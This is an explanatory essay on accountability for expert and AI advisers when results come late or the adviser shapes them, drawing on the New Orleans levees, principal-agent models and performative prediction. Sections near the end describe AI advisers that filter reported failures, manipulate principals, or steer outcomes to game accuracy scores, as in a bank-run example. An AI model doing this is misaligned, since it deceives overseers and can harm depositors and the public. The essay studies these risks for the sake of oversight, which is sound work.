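# Judging expert and AI advisers by results that come late or that the adviser helped to shape

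## How results are meant to keep expert advisers honest

Governments depend on advice that they cannot check themselves. A legislature that asks an engineering agency how to keep the sea out of a city has no practical way to redo the agency's calculations, and few of its members could follow them. But once the walls are built, it can hold hearings, commission an audit and respond to residents' complaints, and its members must eventually face voters whose houses may have flooded. These checks assume that bad advice leads to bad results, which people can see even if they could never have found the flaw in the reasoning. They also assume that advisers will take more care if they expect bad advice to be exposed this way.

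Most of the vocabulary comes from economics and political science. The *principal* is the person or body that receives advice, decides, and has to judge the adviser. Here it is the legislature, and ultimately the voters. The *adviser* is the expert, agency or AI system that knows more than the principal and recommends what to do. In an *ex post check*, the principal, or someone acting for it, judges the adviser by what happened after the principal followed the advice. Such a check has a deadline, the *accountability horizon*, after which a result can no longer affect how anyone judges, rewards or replaces the adviser or the decision-maker. It also requires *attribution*, which means working out how much of a result the advice caused and how much came from everything else. Attribution needs a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the adviser had given, or the principal had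 followed, different advice.

### Answering to a forum

Political scientists treat checking results after the fact as one part of accountability. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines A as accountable to B when there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and formal or informal rules let B reward or punish A for how A performs.

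Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), puts more weight on the exchange between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not accountability in this sense, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. Nor is consulting people beforehand, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that they follow, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office usually cannot enforce its findings, but it exposes the waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the heads of the agency.

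An ex post check is narrower than this. Bovens's forum judges conduct, so it could condemn careless work that turned out well. A principal who cannot follow the work has to infer the conduct from the result, and can mistake careless work for careful work or the reverse.

Advisers also do not fit easily into the scheme. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a survey of the field, leaves experts out on the ground that they have no mandate to issue binding decisions and so do not answer for them politically. The minister who took the advice answers for the decision, so pressure on the adviser has to come through that minister or through whoever appoints, funds or hires the adviser.

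### Patrols and alarms

A legislature has to learn that something went wrong before it can judge anyone. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to find out about its agencies. "Police patrols" are routine inspections in which overseers read documents, commission scientific studies, make field observations and hold hearings (from Magazinnik's summary for MIT students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*). "Fire alarms" are arrangements that let citizens and interest groups do the monitoring. Congress gives them access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

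Patrols, in which Congress routinely inspects agencies, take a lot of time and money, and much of what they examine matters to no constituent. Alarms, which are complaints from citizens and interest groups, require almost no effort from legislators, and answering one earns credit with voters. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may have its agencies well under control even if it seldom inspects them.

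Congress seems to prefer alarms to routine oversight. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's explanation from the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and effort but earns members little political reward. Scholars disagree about how much control oversight gives Congress. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating to them amounts to abdication, and another that thinks oversight is enough to contain the problem. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that an overseer who knows less than the agency can still monitor it by taking cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what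 agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

How well complaints reveal errors depends heavily on who complains. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare the problem to grading, where students complain about unexpectedly low marks but never about unexpectedly high ones. In Prendergast's model of public agencies, which they use, clients likewise object when an official refuses a benefit but keep quiet when an official grants one by mistake. A complainant with extreme views may also raise so many false alarms that the principal stops listening.

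Late results create another difficulty, because people complain only once they feel harm. People who live behind a weak floodwall, for example, feel none until it gives way.

### Five conditions, and a flood in New Orleans

For a result to discipline advice, five things have to be true of it:

1. It occurs within the accountability horizon.
2. Someone observes it.
3. Someone can attribute it to the advice.
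4. Someone independent of the adviser judges it.
5. A consequence reaches the adviser, or whoever controls the adviser.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by Johan Olsen that has counterparts to most of these. In it, accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards and being able to impose sanctions. Olsen's wording leaves timing and the judge's independence implicit, but both matter a great deal when results come late or the adviser helps to interpret them.

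The flood defences of New Orleans test all five. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that designs and builds such works, advised on them for half a century. Congress authorised the project in October 1965, a month after Hurricane Betsy damaged the city. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans*, published in 2006, the Corps first planned barriers at the inlets of Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city. In 1977 a court halted work on the barriers until the Corps produced an adequate environmental study. A review in 1984 recommended higher levees and floodwalls instead, and the head of the Corps approved the change in February 1985, about 20 years before Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005.

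More than twenty years passed between the advice and its test, and ten elections to the House of Representatives took place between the approval and the storm. Bovens notes that members of committees and departments often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas did not work. The Corps still existed in 2005 and could suffer for what it had recommended, but an engineer who had retired in 1995 could suffer little, if at all.

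When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the result was impossible to miss. The foreword by the Corps's leaders to Woolley and Shabman's *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2008) puts the toll at more than 1,600 people dead or missing, and direct flood damage in greater New Orleans at nearly $28 billion. There had been much less to see in the decades before, because even a weak wall keeps a city dry when no great storm comes. Auditors could at least check progress and cost. GAO's *Improved Planning Needed by Corps of Engineers* (1982), an audit by Congress's audit office, found the project only half finished four years after it should have been complete. Such an audit can be done before a hurricane, but it gives little assurance that a finished wall will hold.

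*Attribution* was harder. Katrina was stronger than the storm the Corps had designed the system to withstand, so a wall that failed after water poured over it need not count against the design. Most breaches happened this way. But Woolley and Shabman report, from the engineering inquiry, that one breach on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal occurred before water reached the tops of the walls. Those walls failed under a load they should have carried. A few months after the storm, the Congressional Research Service still listed poor design, faulty construction, bad maintenance, incomplete funding and changes to the original plan among the explanations in circulation. Different parties would be at fault depending on the explanation, since local levee districts did the maintenance, for example, and Congress supplied most of the money.

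The canals also show that judging an adviser by results depends heavily on what the adviser recommended. On the 17th Street Canal the Corps advised higher levees and floodwalls. On the London Avenue Canal it advised gates at the canal's mouth that would close against a surge from the lake, and it estimated that they would cost about a third as much as walls. The local levee district and water board feared that gates would make it harder to pump rainwater out of the city during a storm, and the levee district chose to build walls. In its energy and water appropriations act for the 1992 fiscal year, Congress ordered walls along the canals and set the federal share of the cost at 70 per cent.

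Walls failed on both canals, but the Corps's advice had been followed only on 17th Street. The London Avenue failure still does not clear the Corps entirely, because the levee district designed those walls to the Corps's criteria. Gates might have kept the surge out of the London Avenue Canal, but they might also have left more rainwater in the streets, and engineers can only model what would have happened.

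*Independence.* The Corps set up the main engineering inquiry and commissioned Woolley and Shabman's history of the decisions. But the American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed the engineering findings, the Secretary of Defense had the National Academy of Sciences brought in as well, and a team from the University of California at Berkeley collected its own evidence. Woolley and Shabman were outside contractors who took sole responsibility for their text, and an external panel read a draft. Still, the Corps had asked them for an explanation of its decisions "as opposed to an evaluation", and its staff reviewed two drafts for errors and omissions. The Corps, the adviser being judged, framed the questions and held most of the documents, which gave it a good deal of influence even if nobody abused it.

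*Consequence.* In the foreword to the history, the Corps's leaders accepted that the agency was ultimately responsible for leading the planning, design and construction, and they announced changes to how it assesses and communicates risk. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation to account for the collective outcome without trying to establish which official did what. It suits late results because organisations outlast their officials' careers. Bovens thinks it morally fairer to judge each official by his or her own contribution, but that requires a record of who contributed what, which is hard to assemble after fifty years and many layers of government. A penalty on the organisation also falls largely on people who had no part in the advice.

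### Choosing advisers and changing how they behave

Checking advice after the fact can help the principal in two ways, which Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, call the selection effect and the incentive effect. The selection effect is that the principal learns from results which advisers are competent and well-motivated, and keeps them. The incentive effect is that advisers who expect to be judged later give better advice now. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, similarly write that accountability lets the public "screen and discipline" officials.

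Selection and incentives have different requirements. Selection works even on advisers who never thought about being judged, provided that the result is evidence about the adviser now available and that there is a better one to choose. Congress could use the 2005 flood to decide whom to trust with the next floodwall only to the extent that the Corps of 2005 still shared the staff and methods of the Corps of 1985. The incentive effect depends on what advisers expect when they give their advice. Engineers in 1985 would have had to believe that, if the floodwall failed decades later, they or an organisation they cared about would lose something that mattered. A late result can therefore help in choosing among long-lived agencies even when the prospect of it has almost no influence on the individuals who work in them.

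The threat of replacement also depends on who else is available. In the models that Cameron and Gordon describe, a voter gains nothing by punishing past misconduct if the replacement would be worse, so a rational voter uses the record only to forecast what the incumbent will do next. Likewise, an adviser with no credible rival has little to fear from a bad result.

Gersen and Stephenson argue that accountability can make advice worse when the principal is very unsure about both the effects of its options and the adviser's abilities and motives. The principal often remains unsure about the effects even after it acts, especially when the right decision depended on probabilities. It may then reward an adviser for recommending what a good adviser would be expected to recommend, rather than what would actually serve its interests.

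### When the adviser is an AI system

The five conditions apply to an AI adviser as they do to an engineering agency, but three facts about such systems bear on them.

One AI system may advise many bodies at once. That could make it easier to attribute results to the advice, since the same advice produces results in many places. But if every city follows the same model, there may be no city that did otherwise to compare them with. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* also points out that another AI output is nearly free, while review generally requires attention to the particular case, and that an error can spread through a whole organisation before anyone recognises it.

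An AI system may also help to measure the results. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that where AI selects the documents, drafts the memos and shapes the performance signals, organisations may absorb failures internally, so fewer become public even if the underlying risk has not fallen. In Niu's comparison of countries between 2016 and 2024, those with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. That fits the argument, but these countries may simply have had fewer failures because they were better run. Either way, when the adviser helps to keep the record, it is no longer safe to assume that results will be observed and independently judged.

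Finally, the provider may replace the model within about a year, well before anyone can tell whether a levee or a pension reform has worked. Any consequence then has to fall on the company that built the model or the agency that chose it, and the principal has to decide how far the old model's record applies to its successor. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislatures can delegate to central banks and other expert bodies because legislatures can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. Rost is concerned with a hypothetical system far more capable than its overseers, which would understand them much better than they understood it. With the systems that governments already use, taking the power back may be as simple as ending a contract, but governments still need to assess a system's performance to know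 when to do so.

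## Models of judging an adviser when results are late or unclear

Since about 1970, economists have studied how a principal, such as an employer or client, should reward an agent whose work the principal cannot watch. Their basic model also applies to advisers. The agent chooses how much care to take, and care takes effort. The result depends partly on that care and partly on luck, and the principal bases the agent's pay on it. Tying pay more closely to results gives the agent more reason to take care, but it also exposes the agent to more risk, for which a cautious agent will want compensation. The principal therefore has to weigh the stronger incentive against the extra pay.

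### When a result is worth using

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when extra information improves such an arrangement. The answer, which economists now call the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal is valuable if and only if the principal can learn something from it about what the agent did, beyond what the result already reveals. Write e for the agent's care, x for the result and y for the signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the probabilities split like this:

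f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

In that case y depends on care only through x, so a principal who knows x learns nothing more about e from y.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple version in which the agent chooses between low and high care. The best payment s(x) then satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

where u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the chances of result x under low and high care, and λ and μ are positive constants. If a result is equally likely either way, the bracket is zero and the agent gets a flat wage. The more typical a result is of low care, the less the agent gets. Oddly, the principal in this model has nothing to find out, because the payment rule already makes high care worthwhile. The best rule still looks as if the principal were weighing evidence about the agent.

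Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, although the principle does not determine how much. A signal also does not lose its value by arriving late. Holmström concludes that pay should depend on lagged information whenever valuable information comes with a delay, and criticises the firms that let executives sell their incentive options so quickly in the 1990s. A principal can do this by holding back part of the reward until the late result is in, which is fairly easy with a chief executive's shares but much harder with an engineer who has already retired.

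Information about luck also matters, because it helps attribute a result to its cause. One of Holmström's 1979 examples is a repairman whose machine may break down because of a part he maintains or a part he cannot control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault lay outside his control. Otherwise, it costs the owner more to get the same care. The finding that some New Orleans walls failed before water reached the top was similar information about the cause of a failure.

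The principle also excludes some evidence that people would naturally use. If a householder can make a burglary less likely but cannot influence how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest, however large the loss. Similarly, if an engineer's care affects whether a wall fails but not how many people live behind it, the number of deaths provides no further evidence about the engineer, although it will greatly affect how angry the public is.

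Because investigations cost money, Holmström also considers principals who look for further evidence either only after a bad enough result or at random. An inquiry after a disaster is an example of the first approach, but it can reveal a weak floodwall only after the wall has failed. A random inspection might find the weakness in any year.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to governments. Holmström's original proof of the informativeness principle uses a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only that small changes in care would not benefit the agent, although *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says economists believe the principle to be the most robust result in this literature. More importantly, the principal in these models can commit to a finely graded payment rule, while voters and legislatures mostly choose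 between keeping someone and replacing them.

Rewarding the results that arrive in time can also backfire. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents with two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. When the tasks compete directly and the second is essential but impossible to measure, it is best not to reward measured performance at all. Advice whose benefits appear sooner than its harms raises much the same problem. Gersen and Stephenson warn that publishing a policy's short-term effects while its long-term effects stay hidden can make officials behave worse, because voters reasonably use the effects they can see to judge the whole policy.

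### When it pays to choose the popular policy

Political scientists model the relationship with an election instead of a contract. In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's 2001 model, the voters are the principal, and the executive, who knows more than they do, corresponds to the adviser. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) describes and extends this model.

An executive has to choose between two policies. Everyone wants whichever policy works, and the popular policy is the one voters think is more likely to work. The executive has private information about which policy is right. This information is more reliable if the executive is competent, but even a less competent executive knows more than the voters do. The voters see which policy the executive chooses, and they may or may not learn how it turned out before the election. They then keep the executive or elect a challenger,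 whichever seems more likely to be competent.

Gersen and Stephenson illustrate the danger with a numerical example. Regulation, the popular policy, has a 60% chance of being right. Half the executives are experts, who always know the right policy, and the other half are ordinary, with information that is right 75% of the time. If everyone follows their information, experts regulate 60% of the time and ordinary executives 55%. Voters should therefore raise their belief that an executive is an expert from 50% to about 52% if the executive regulates, and lower it to about 47% if the executive does not.

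An ordinary executive whose information favours not regulating has a 67% chance of being right, and the voters would want the executive to act on that information. But doing so makes the executive look slightly less expert, which may be enough to lose a close election. In this model, *pandering* means choosing the popular policy for this reason. Ordinary executives do not always pander, because if they did, only experts would ever choose the unpopular policy, and choosing it would make an executive look expert.

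Gersen and Stephenson leave the timing of results out of this example. To add it, let r be the chance that voters see the result before the election. Suppose that the challenger has an even chance of being an expert and that the executive cares only about winning. An executive who chooses the unpopular policy wins only if voters see the result in time and it is a success, which has a chance of 2r/3. An executive who panders wins if voters see no result in time, or if they see that the popular policy worked, which has a chance of (1 − r) + r/3. Following the evidence gives the executive a better chance of winning only if r is above 75%. An executive who also cares about getting the policy right would follow the evidence at a lower r, but late results still favour pandering.

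The incentive to pander is strongest when the executive and the challenger have similar reputations, since a small change in voters' beliefs can then decide the election. An executive who is far behind needs a visible success. This can lead to what Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts called "fake leadership", in which a weak executive picks an unpopular policy that even the executive thinks is wrong, hoping to get lucky. This happens only if voters are much more likely to see the result of the unpopular policy than that of the popular one. With the numbers above, and a challenger whom voters think 55% likely to be an expert, an ordinary executive with evidence for regulation would be tempted only if voters were more than four and a half times as likely to see the unpopular policy's result.

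Snyder (2011) retells one of this research's historical examples in an account for Stanford's business school. Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election in 1950, at the height of the McCarthy era. Seven months after denouncing a loyalty oath for university staff, he proposed a law that made all state employees swear they were not communists. Shotts argues from Warren's later writings that Warren knew the law would probably be ineffective. Voters were unlikely to find that out before the election.

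Press scrutiny does not always reduce pandering. In Ashworth and Shotts's model, voters keep an executive who does the popular thing unless someone proves it wrong, but keep one who does the unpopular thing only if someone proves it right. Accurate news coverage would remove this incentive to pander. But an honest press that sometimes makes mistakes can increase pandering, because an executive with a sound but unpopular policy may fear that the press will wrongly condemn it.

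In work with Alexander Hirsch, Devdariani adds that voters have to spend effort to learn about results. They look only for evidence that could change their vote, and generally look harder after an unpopular choice. That can make executives more honest, or it can create or worsen pandering, but it never produces fake leadership.

Devdariani also models an attribution problem in which voters feel the combined effect of a policy and an outside shock but cannot separate the two. The motivating case is Georgia, where voters turned against the government after the currency fell sharply from the end of 2014, although the government could do little about it. Politicians in the model see the shock coming. If it is large enough to decide the election by itself, they have no reason to pander, so they follow their information. If it is moderate, they pander, either to recover from a losing position or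 to protect a winning one. Overall, voters do worse when politicians can foresee the shock.

In *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), candidates who want only to win office "anti-pander", meaning that they overreact to their private information rather than lean towards popular opinion. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on the details of the contest, and late results need not lead to pandering.

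### Policies that have not worked yet

In the models above, the executive has a policy that might work. Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, consider politicians who may not have one. A competent politician sometimes develops a well-designed policy during a two-period term, while an incompetent one never does. A good policy may visibly succeed before the election, but if it is slow to take effect, it looks the same until then as a bad policy, which never visibly succeeds.

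Incompetent politicians take advantage of this by sometimes introducing bad policies, especially late in the term, to pass for competent politicians who have been unlucky. Competent politicians introduce a good policy as soon as they have one and otherwise wait. Policies from early in a term are therefore better on average. If a good policy has a 50% chance of showing success in each period, the odds that an early policy is well designed are twice the odds for a late one. As that chance falls, the difference shrinks, incompetent politicians act more often, and voters are worse off.

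Sincere politicians ask for patience too. Gibbs and Shaver cite Ronald Reagan, who said in 1982 that his economic programme would work if people gave it time, and Barack Obama, who warned in 2010 that health care costs would not fall overnight. Voters cannot tell from such a request alone whether the policy is good. The model leaves out policies that cause recognisable harm before the election, although such harm would make bluffing riskier. That omission seems reasonable for a weak floodwall in calm weather, but less so for a badly designed tax that people start paying at once.

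### Other ways that accountability can distort decisions

Pandering is one of five distortions that, according to Gersen and Stephenson, arise when principals reward officials for choosing what a good official would be expected to choose. The table shows the beliefs principals would form if everyone acted honestly. Those beliefs give officials a reason to stop acting honestly.

| Distortion | What the official does | Example | What the principal would infer from honest choices |
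|---|---|---|---|
| Pandering | Chooses the popular policy against private evidence | An executive regulates because voters expect it | Expert: 52% after the popular choice, 47% after the unpopular one |
| Posturing | Takes a bold step without evidence for it | A prime minister takes emergency action that is right only 20% of the time | Expert: 100% after the bold step, 44% after the routine one |
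| Persistence | Keeps a policy despite new evidence against it | An agency sticks with a privatisation that is going badly | Experts never need to reverse, so a reversal shows that the official is not an expert |
| Populism | Treats an unpopular group too harshly | A transport secretary requires cameras in cars to show independence from the industry | Public-spirited: 100% after requiring them, 33% after declining |
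| Political correctness | Favours a sympathetic group too much | An official backs an affirmative action programme while privately thinking it unwise | Fair-minded: 100% after backing it, 67% after rejecting it |

These distortions can make decisions much worse. In the camera example, an honest public-spirited secretary always decides correctly and one who serves the industry is right half the time by chance, so 75% of decisions are correct overall. If the public-spirited secretary protects their reputation by always requiring cameras, the figure falls to 50%. In the affirmative action example, it can fall from 90% to 50%. Yet the principal may learn more about officials in these two cases, because the biased ones become easier to recognise. A principal could reasonably accept a few bad decisions in return if the official has many more to make.

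Persistence is a particular problem when results are slow. An adviser who has recommended a 20-year programme will usually see signs of trouble long before the principal does, but admitting a mistake then would suggest that the adviser is not an expert, since an expert would never have one to admit.

### What governments can do about it

The most direct remedy is to hold officials less strictly to account. A government can give the decision to a court or an independent agency, lengthen terms of office, limit the number of terms, or make one official responsible for many issues so that no single issue decides the official's future. Gersen and Stephenson think such measures make sense where the distortions are severe. But they also take away some of the principal's power to choose good officials and discipline bad ones.

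Another possibility is to let the principal see less of what officials decide and more of what happens afterwards. Officials then have less reason to choose options just because they look good. This is difficult in practice because the same newspapers and auditors tend to report both decisions and results. It also doesn't help when nobody will see the result for twenty years.

The principal can also appoint an overseer. An independent body that can comment on decisions but not block them, such as the Congressional Budget Office, has little reason to hide its opinion. The official's reputation improves when the overseer agrees and suffers when it criticizes, so the official has more reason to do what seems right. Even a fairly inaccurate overseer helps somewhat. This may be the most useful remedy when results come late, because the second opinion is available at the time of the decision.

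Giving the overseer a veto creates two problems. Suppose that a president is right 80% of the time when nationalising an industry, and that a court's own assessment is right 60% of the time. Even when the court disagrees, there is a 73% chance that the president is right, so a sensible court gives way. But if the court always gives way, voters learn nothing from its approval. If the court does intervene, the president can take a popular but foolish decision and rely on the court to stop it, which Gersen and Stephenson call the bailout effect.

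Overseers who care about their own reputations have a further reason to agree with the official. In another example, the official and the overseer each have a 70% chance of being an expert. If they disagree, at least one cannot be an expert, and voters lower their estimate of each one's chance to about 40%. If they agree, it rises to about 78%. An overseer with doubts may therefore keep quiet. In some special cases, even an honest, independent overseer can make things worse by turning a safe election into a close one, which gives the official a reason to pander that did not exist before.

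### Delay, error and filtering compared

Late results, mistaken verdicts and verdicts that the adviser has tampered with all weaken after-the-fact checks in different ways. Suppose that a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%, and that the principal initially considers each equally likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing a success raises the principal's probability that the adviser is good to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Seeing a failure lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. A failure is more informative than a success because even poor advisers usually succeed.

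This example treats three problems separately. With *delay*, the principal sees the result in time in only one case in five, so its belief usually stays at 50%. With *error*, 30% of verdicts are wrong, in either direction. With *filtering*, the adviser gets 80% of its failures reported as successes. The last two columns of the table assume that the principal dismisses an adviser after a reported failure and hires a replacement with an even chance of being good.

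| | Belief after a reported success | Belief after a reported failure | How often the principal hears of a failure | Chance of having a good adviser afterwards | How much lower a good adviser's risk of dismissal is than a poor one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, correct verdicts | 60% | 20% | 25% | 57.5% | 30 points |
| Delay | 60% | 20% | 5% | 51.5% | 6 points |
| Error | 55% | 42.5% | 40% | 53% | 12 points |
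| Filtering | 51.6% | 20% | 5% | 51.5% | 6 points |

With these numbers, delay does as much damage as filtering to both selection and incentives, because in either case the principal learns of only a fifth of the failures. The principal would need a penalty five times as heavy to restore the original incentive. Error does less damage to selection and incentives, but it is worse for good advisers, who face a 34% chance of dismissal instead of 10%.

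A principal waiting for a delayed result knows that it has no verdict yet, whereas under filtering it gets a verdict every time, and 95% of the verdicts are favourable. After ten reported successes in a row, a principal that takes the reports at face value will be 98% sure that the adviser is good, when it should be only 65% sure. A poor adviser has a 43% chance of being reported successful ten times in a row under filtering, compared with less than 1% if the reports were honest.

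The three problems also need different remedies. Independent errors tend to average out over many pieces of advice, and a principal can handle some delay by holding back rewards. Dealing with filtering requires either verdicts that the adviser cannot influence or a payment rule designed for advisers who can affect the results.

### Do these models limit the harm from a more capable adviser?

In the models discussed so far, the adviser knows more than the principal but isn't much cleverer. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this literature can also be used to predict the behavior of an adviser far more capable than the people it advises.

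The economist Robin Hanson argues that it does in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than those they can't, and that this gap will grow. In one of his examples, investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

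Hanson treats this as a claim about *agency rents*, the extra that agents can earn because others cannot see everything they know and do. Economists have found many things that make such relationships harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational agent, which Hanson regards as infinitely smart, and the rents are usually modest. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in line with the value of what agents do, so that principals still gain overall. Hanson doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom would be worse off with more capable candidates. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should therefore show why.

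Carlier and Davidson replied after going through the literature and consulting several economists. Their main objection was that in nearly all of these models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. People often fear that advanced AI will find a harmful action nobody thought of, and a model that assumes this can't happen cannot show that it is unlikely. The agents may be perfectly rational, but the principals usually are too. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

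They also objected that the models generally assume courts will enforce contracts, which may not hold against a very powerful system. Small changes in the assumptions also alter the results a good deal, so modest rents in one setting are weak evidence about rents in another. Their last objection was that rents measure what an agent gains from the job, not what it does with those gains later. Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually large rents, because the main loss would come when AI systems used the influence they had accumulated.

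Carlier and Davidson did not claim that the literature predicts disaster. They thought new models could help estimate how much AI agents would gain, which would be more if monitoring were harder and tasks more complex, and less if easily copied systems competed with each other. They were less hopeful about modelling actions the principal has not foreseen, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if this mattered a great deal, economists would already have had reason to model it, and that those who think AI is different could do so now.

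Carlier and Davidson seem right that the existing models set no upper limit on the harm. Holmström's principal can learn from a result only because it knows how likely each action the agent might take is to produce that result. A principal that has never thought of a particular action may see its effects and attribute them to luck. Hanson's child monarch is in a similar position, and much depends on whether a rival adviser is willing and able to explain what happened.

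Hanson argues more convincingly that intelligence alone need not make an adviser more harmful, and that those who expect it to should explain how. But Hanson also lists noisy outcomes and impatience among the things that make agents harder to control, and both matter more when results take decades.

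## Models of advisers who influence the results they are judged on

Advice is hard to judge by its results because it is meant to change them. An adviser who can foresee the effect of its advice may choose advice that will look right afterwards, without hiding anything or falsifying any record.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people often changes what they do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the event it predicts because people act on it.

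Such a forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) has an example of each. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. A principal who checked only whether forecasts came true would credit the video site and blame the traffic service. But the visitor might have ignored the video without the promotion, and the traffic forecast might have come true if drivers had not acted on it.

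People also react to forecasts about themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) links some of these cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. For example, bank customers who learn what raises a credit score may change those details of their finances without becoming safer borrowers.

Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote changes continuously with the published forecast. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so some forecast, called a *fixed point*, must equal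 the result it produces.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster whose predictions influence the outcome can be accurate by learning how the world works at present or by steering it into a state that is easier to predict. An accuracy score does not show how much each contributed.

Developers often deal with a changing world by retraining their model on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, roughly speaking, this process settles down when the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The final model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the new data never contradict the model, even if another model would have led to smaller errors. Good calibration doesn't guarantee small errors either. It means, for instance, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *Revisiting the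 Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can be calibrated, in a demanding sense, on the outcomes they bring about and still have the largest possible prediction error.

### When a reward for accuracy rewards steering

People usually grade probability forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. One such rule uses squared error. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects a penalty of 0.21, while one who says 90% expects 0.25. But honest forecasters also expect lower penalties on more predictable events. If the chance is 90%, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of only 0.09. This is harmless when forecasters can't change the chance of the event, but those who can also lower their expected penalty by pushing it towards 0% or 100%.

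Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual chance of a run is

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each equal the chance of a run that they produce. Depositors would presumably want 10%, but the squared-error rule gives 90% the same expected penalty, 0.09. A forecast of 100% scores best. It raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6%, and its expected penalty is 0.054. An adviser that cared only about its accuracy score would therefore exaggerate the danger and very probably bring down the bank.

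Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the probability it produces. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. The principal can choose a scoring rule that makes this gap arbitrarily small only when there are two possible outcomes. Even then, the rewards vary so much that an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another.

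Changing how an AI system learns is more promising. Developers can adjust the forecast while treating the world as fixed, then see how the world responds, and repeat. The forecast then tends to reach a fixed point. Which one it reaches may depend on the starting forecast, but not on how predictable the outcome is. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%.

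An AI adviser might not try to steer outcomes, since a model that learns from past events gets no reward for influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways steering could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour systems whose forecasts happen to make themselves true. Or a model might learn from past events to aim for accuracy, then discover once in use that it can influence events.

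### Options that nobody tries

A principal can instead ask for a separate forecast for each option. If forecasts affect the world only through the principal's choice, they can influence which option the principal chooses but not what happens under that option.

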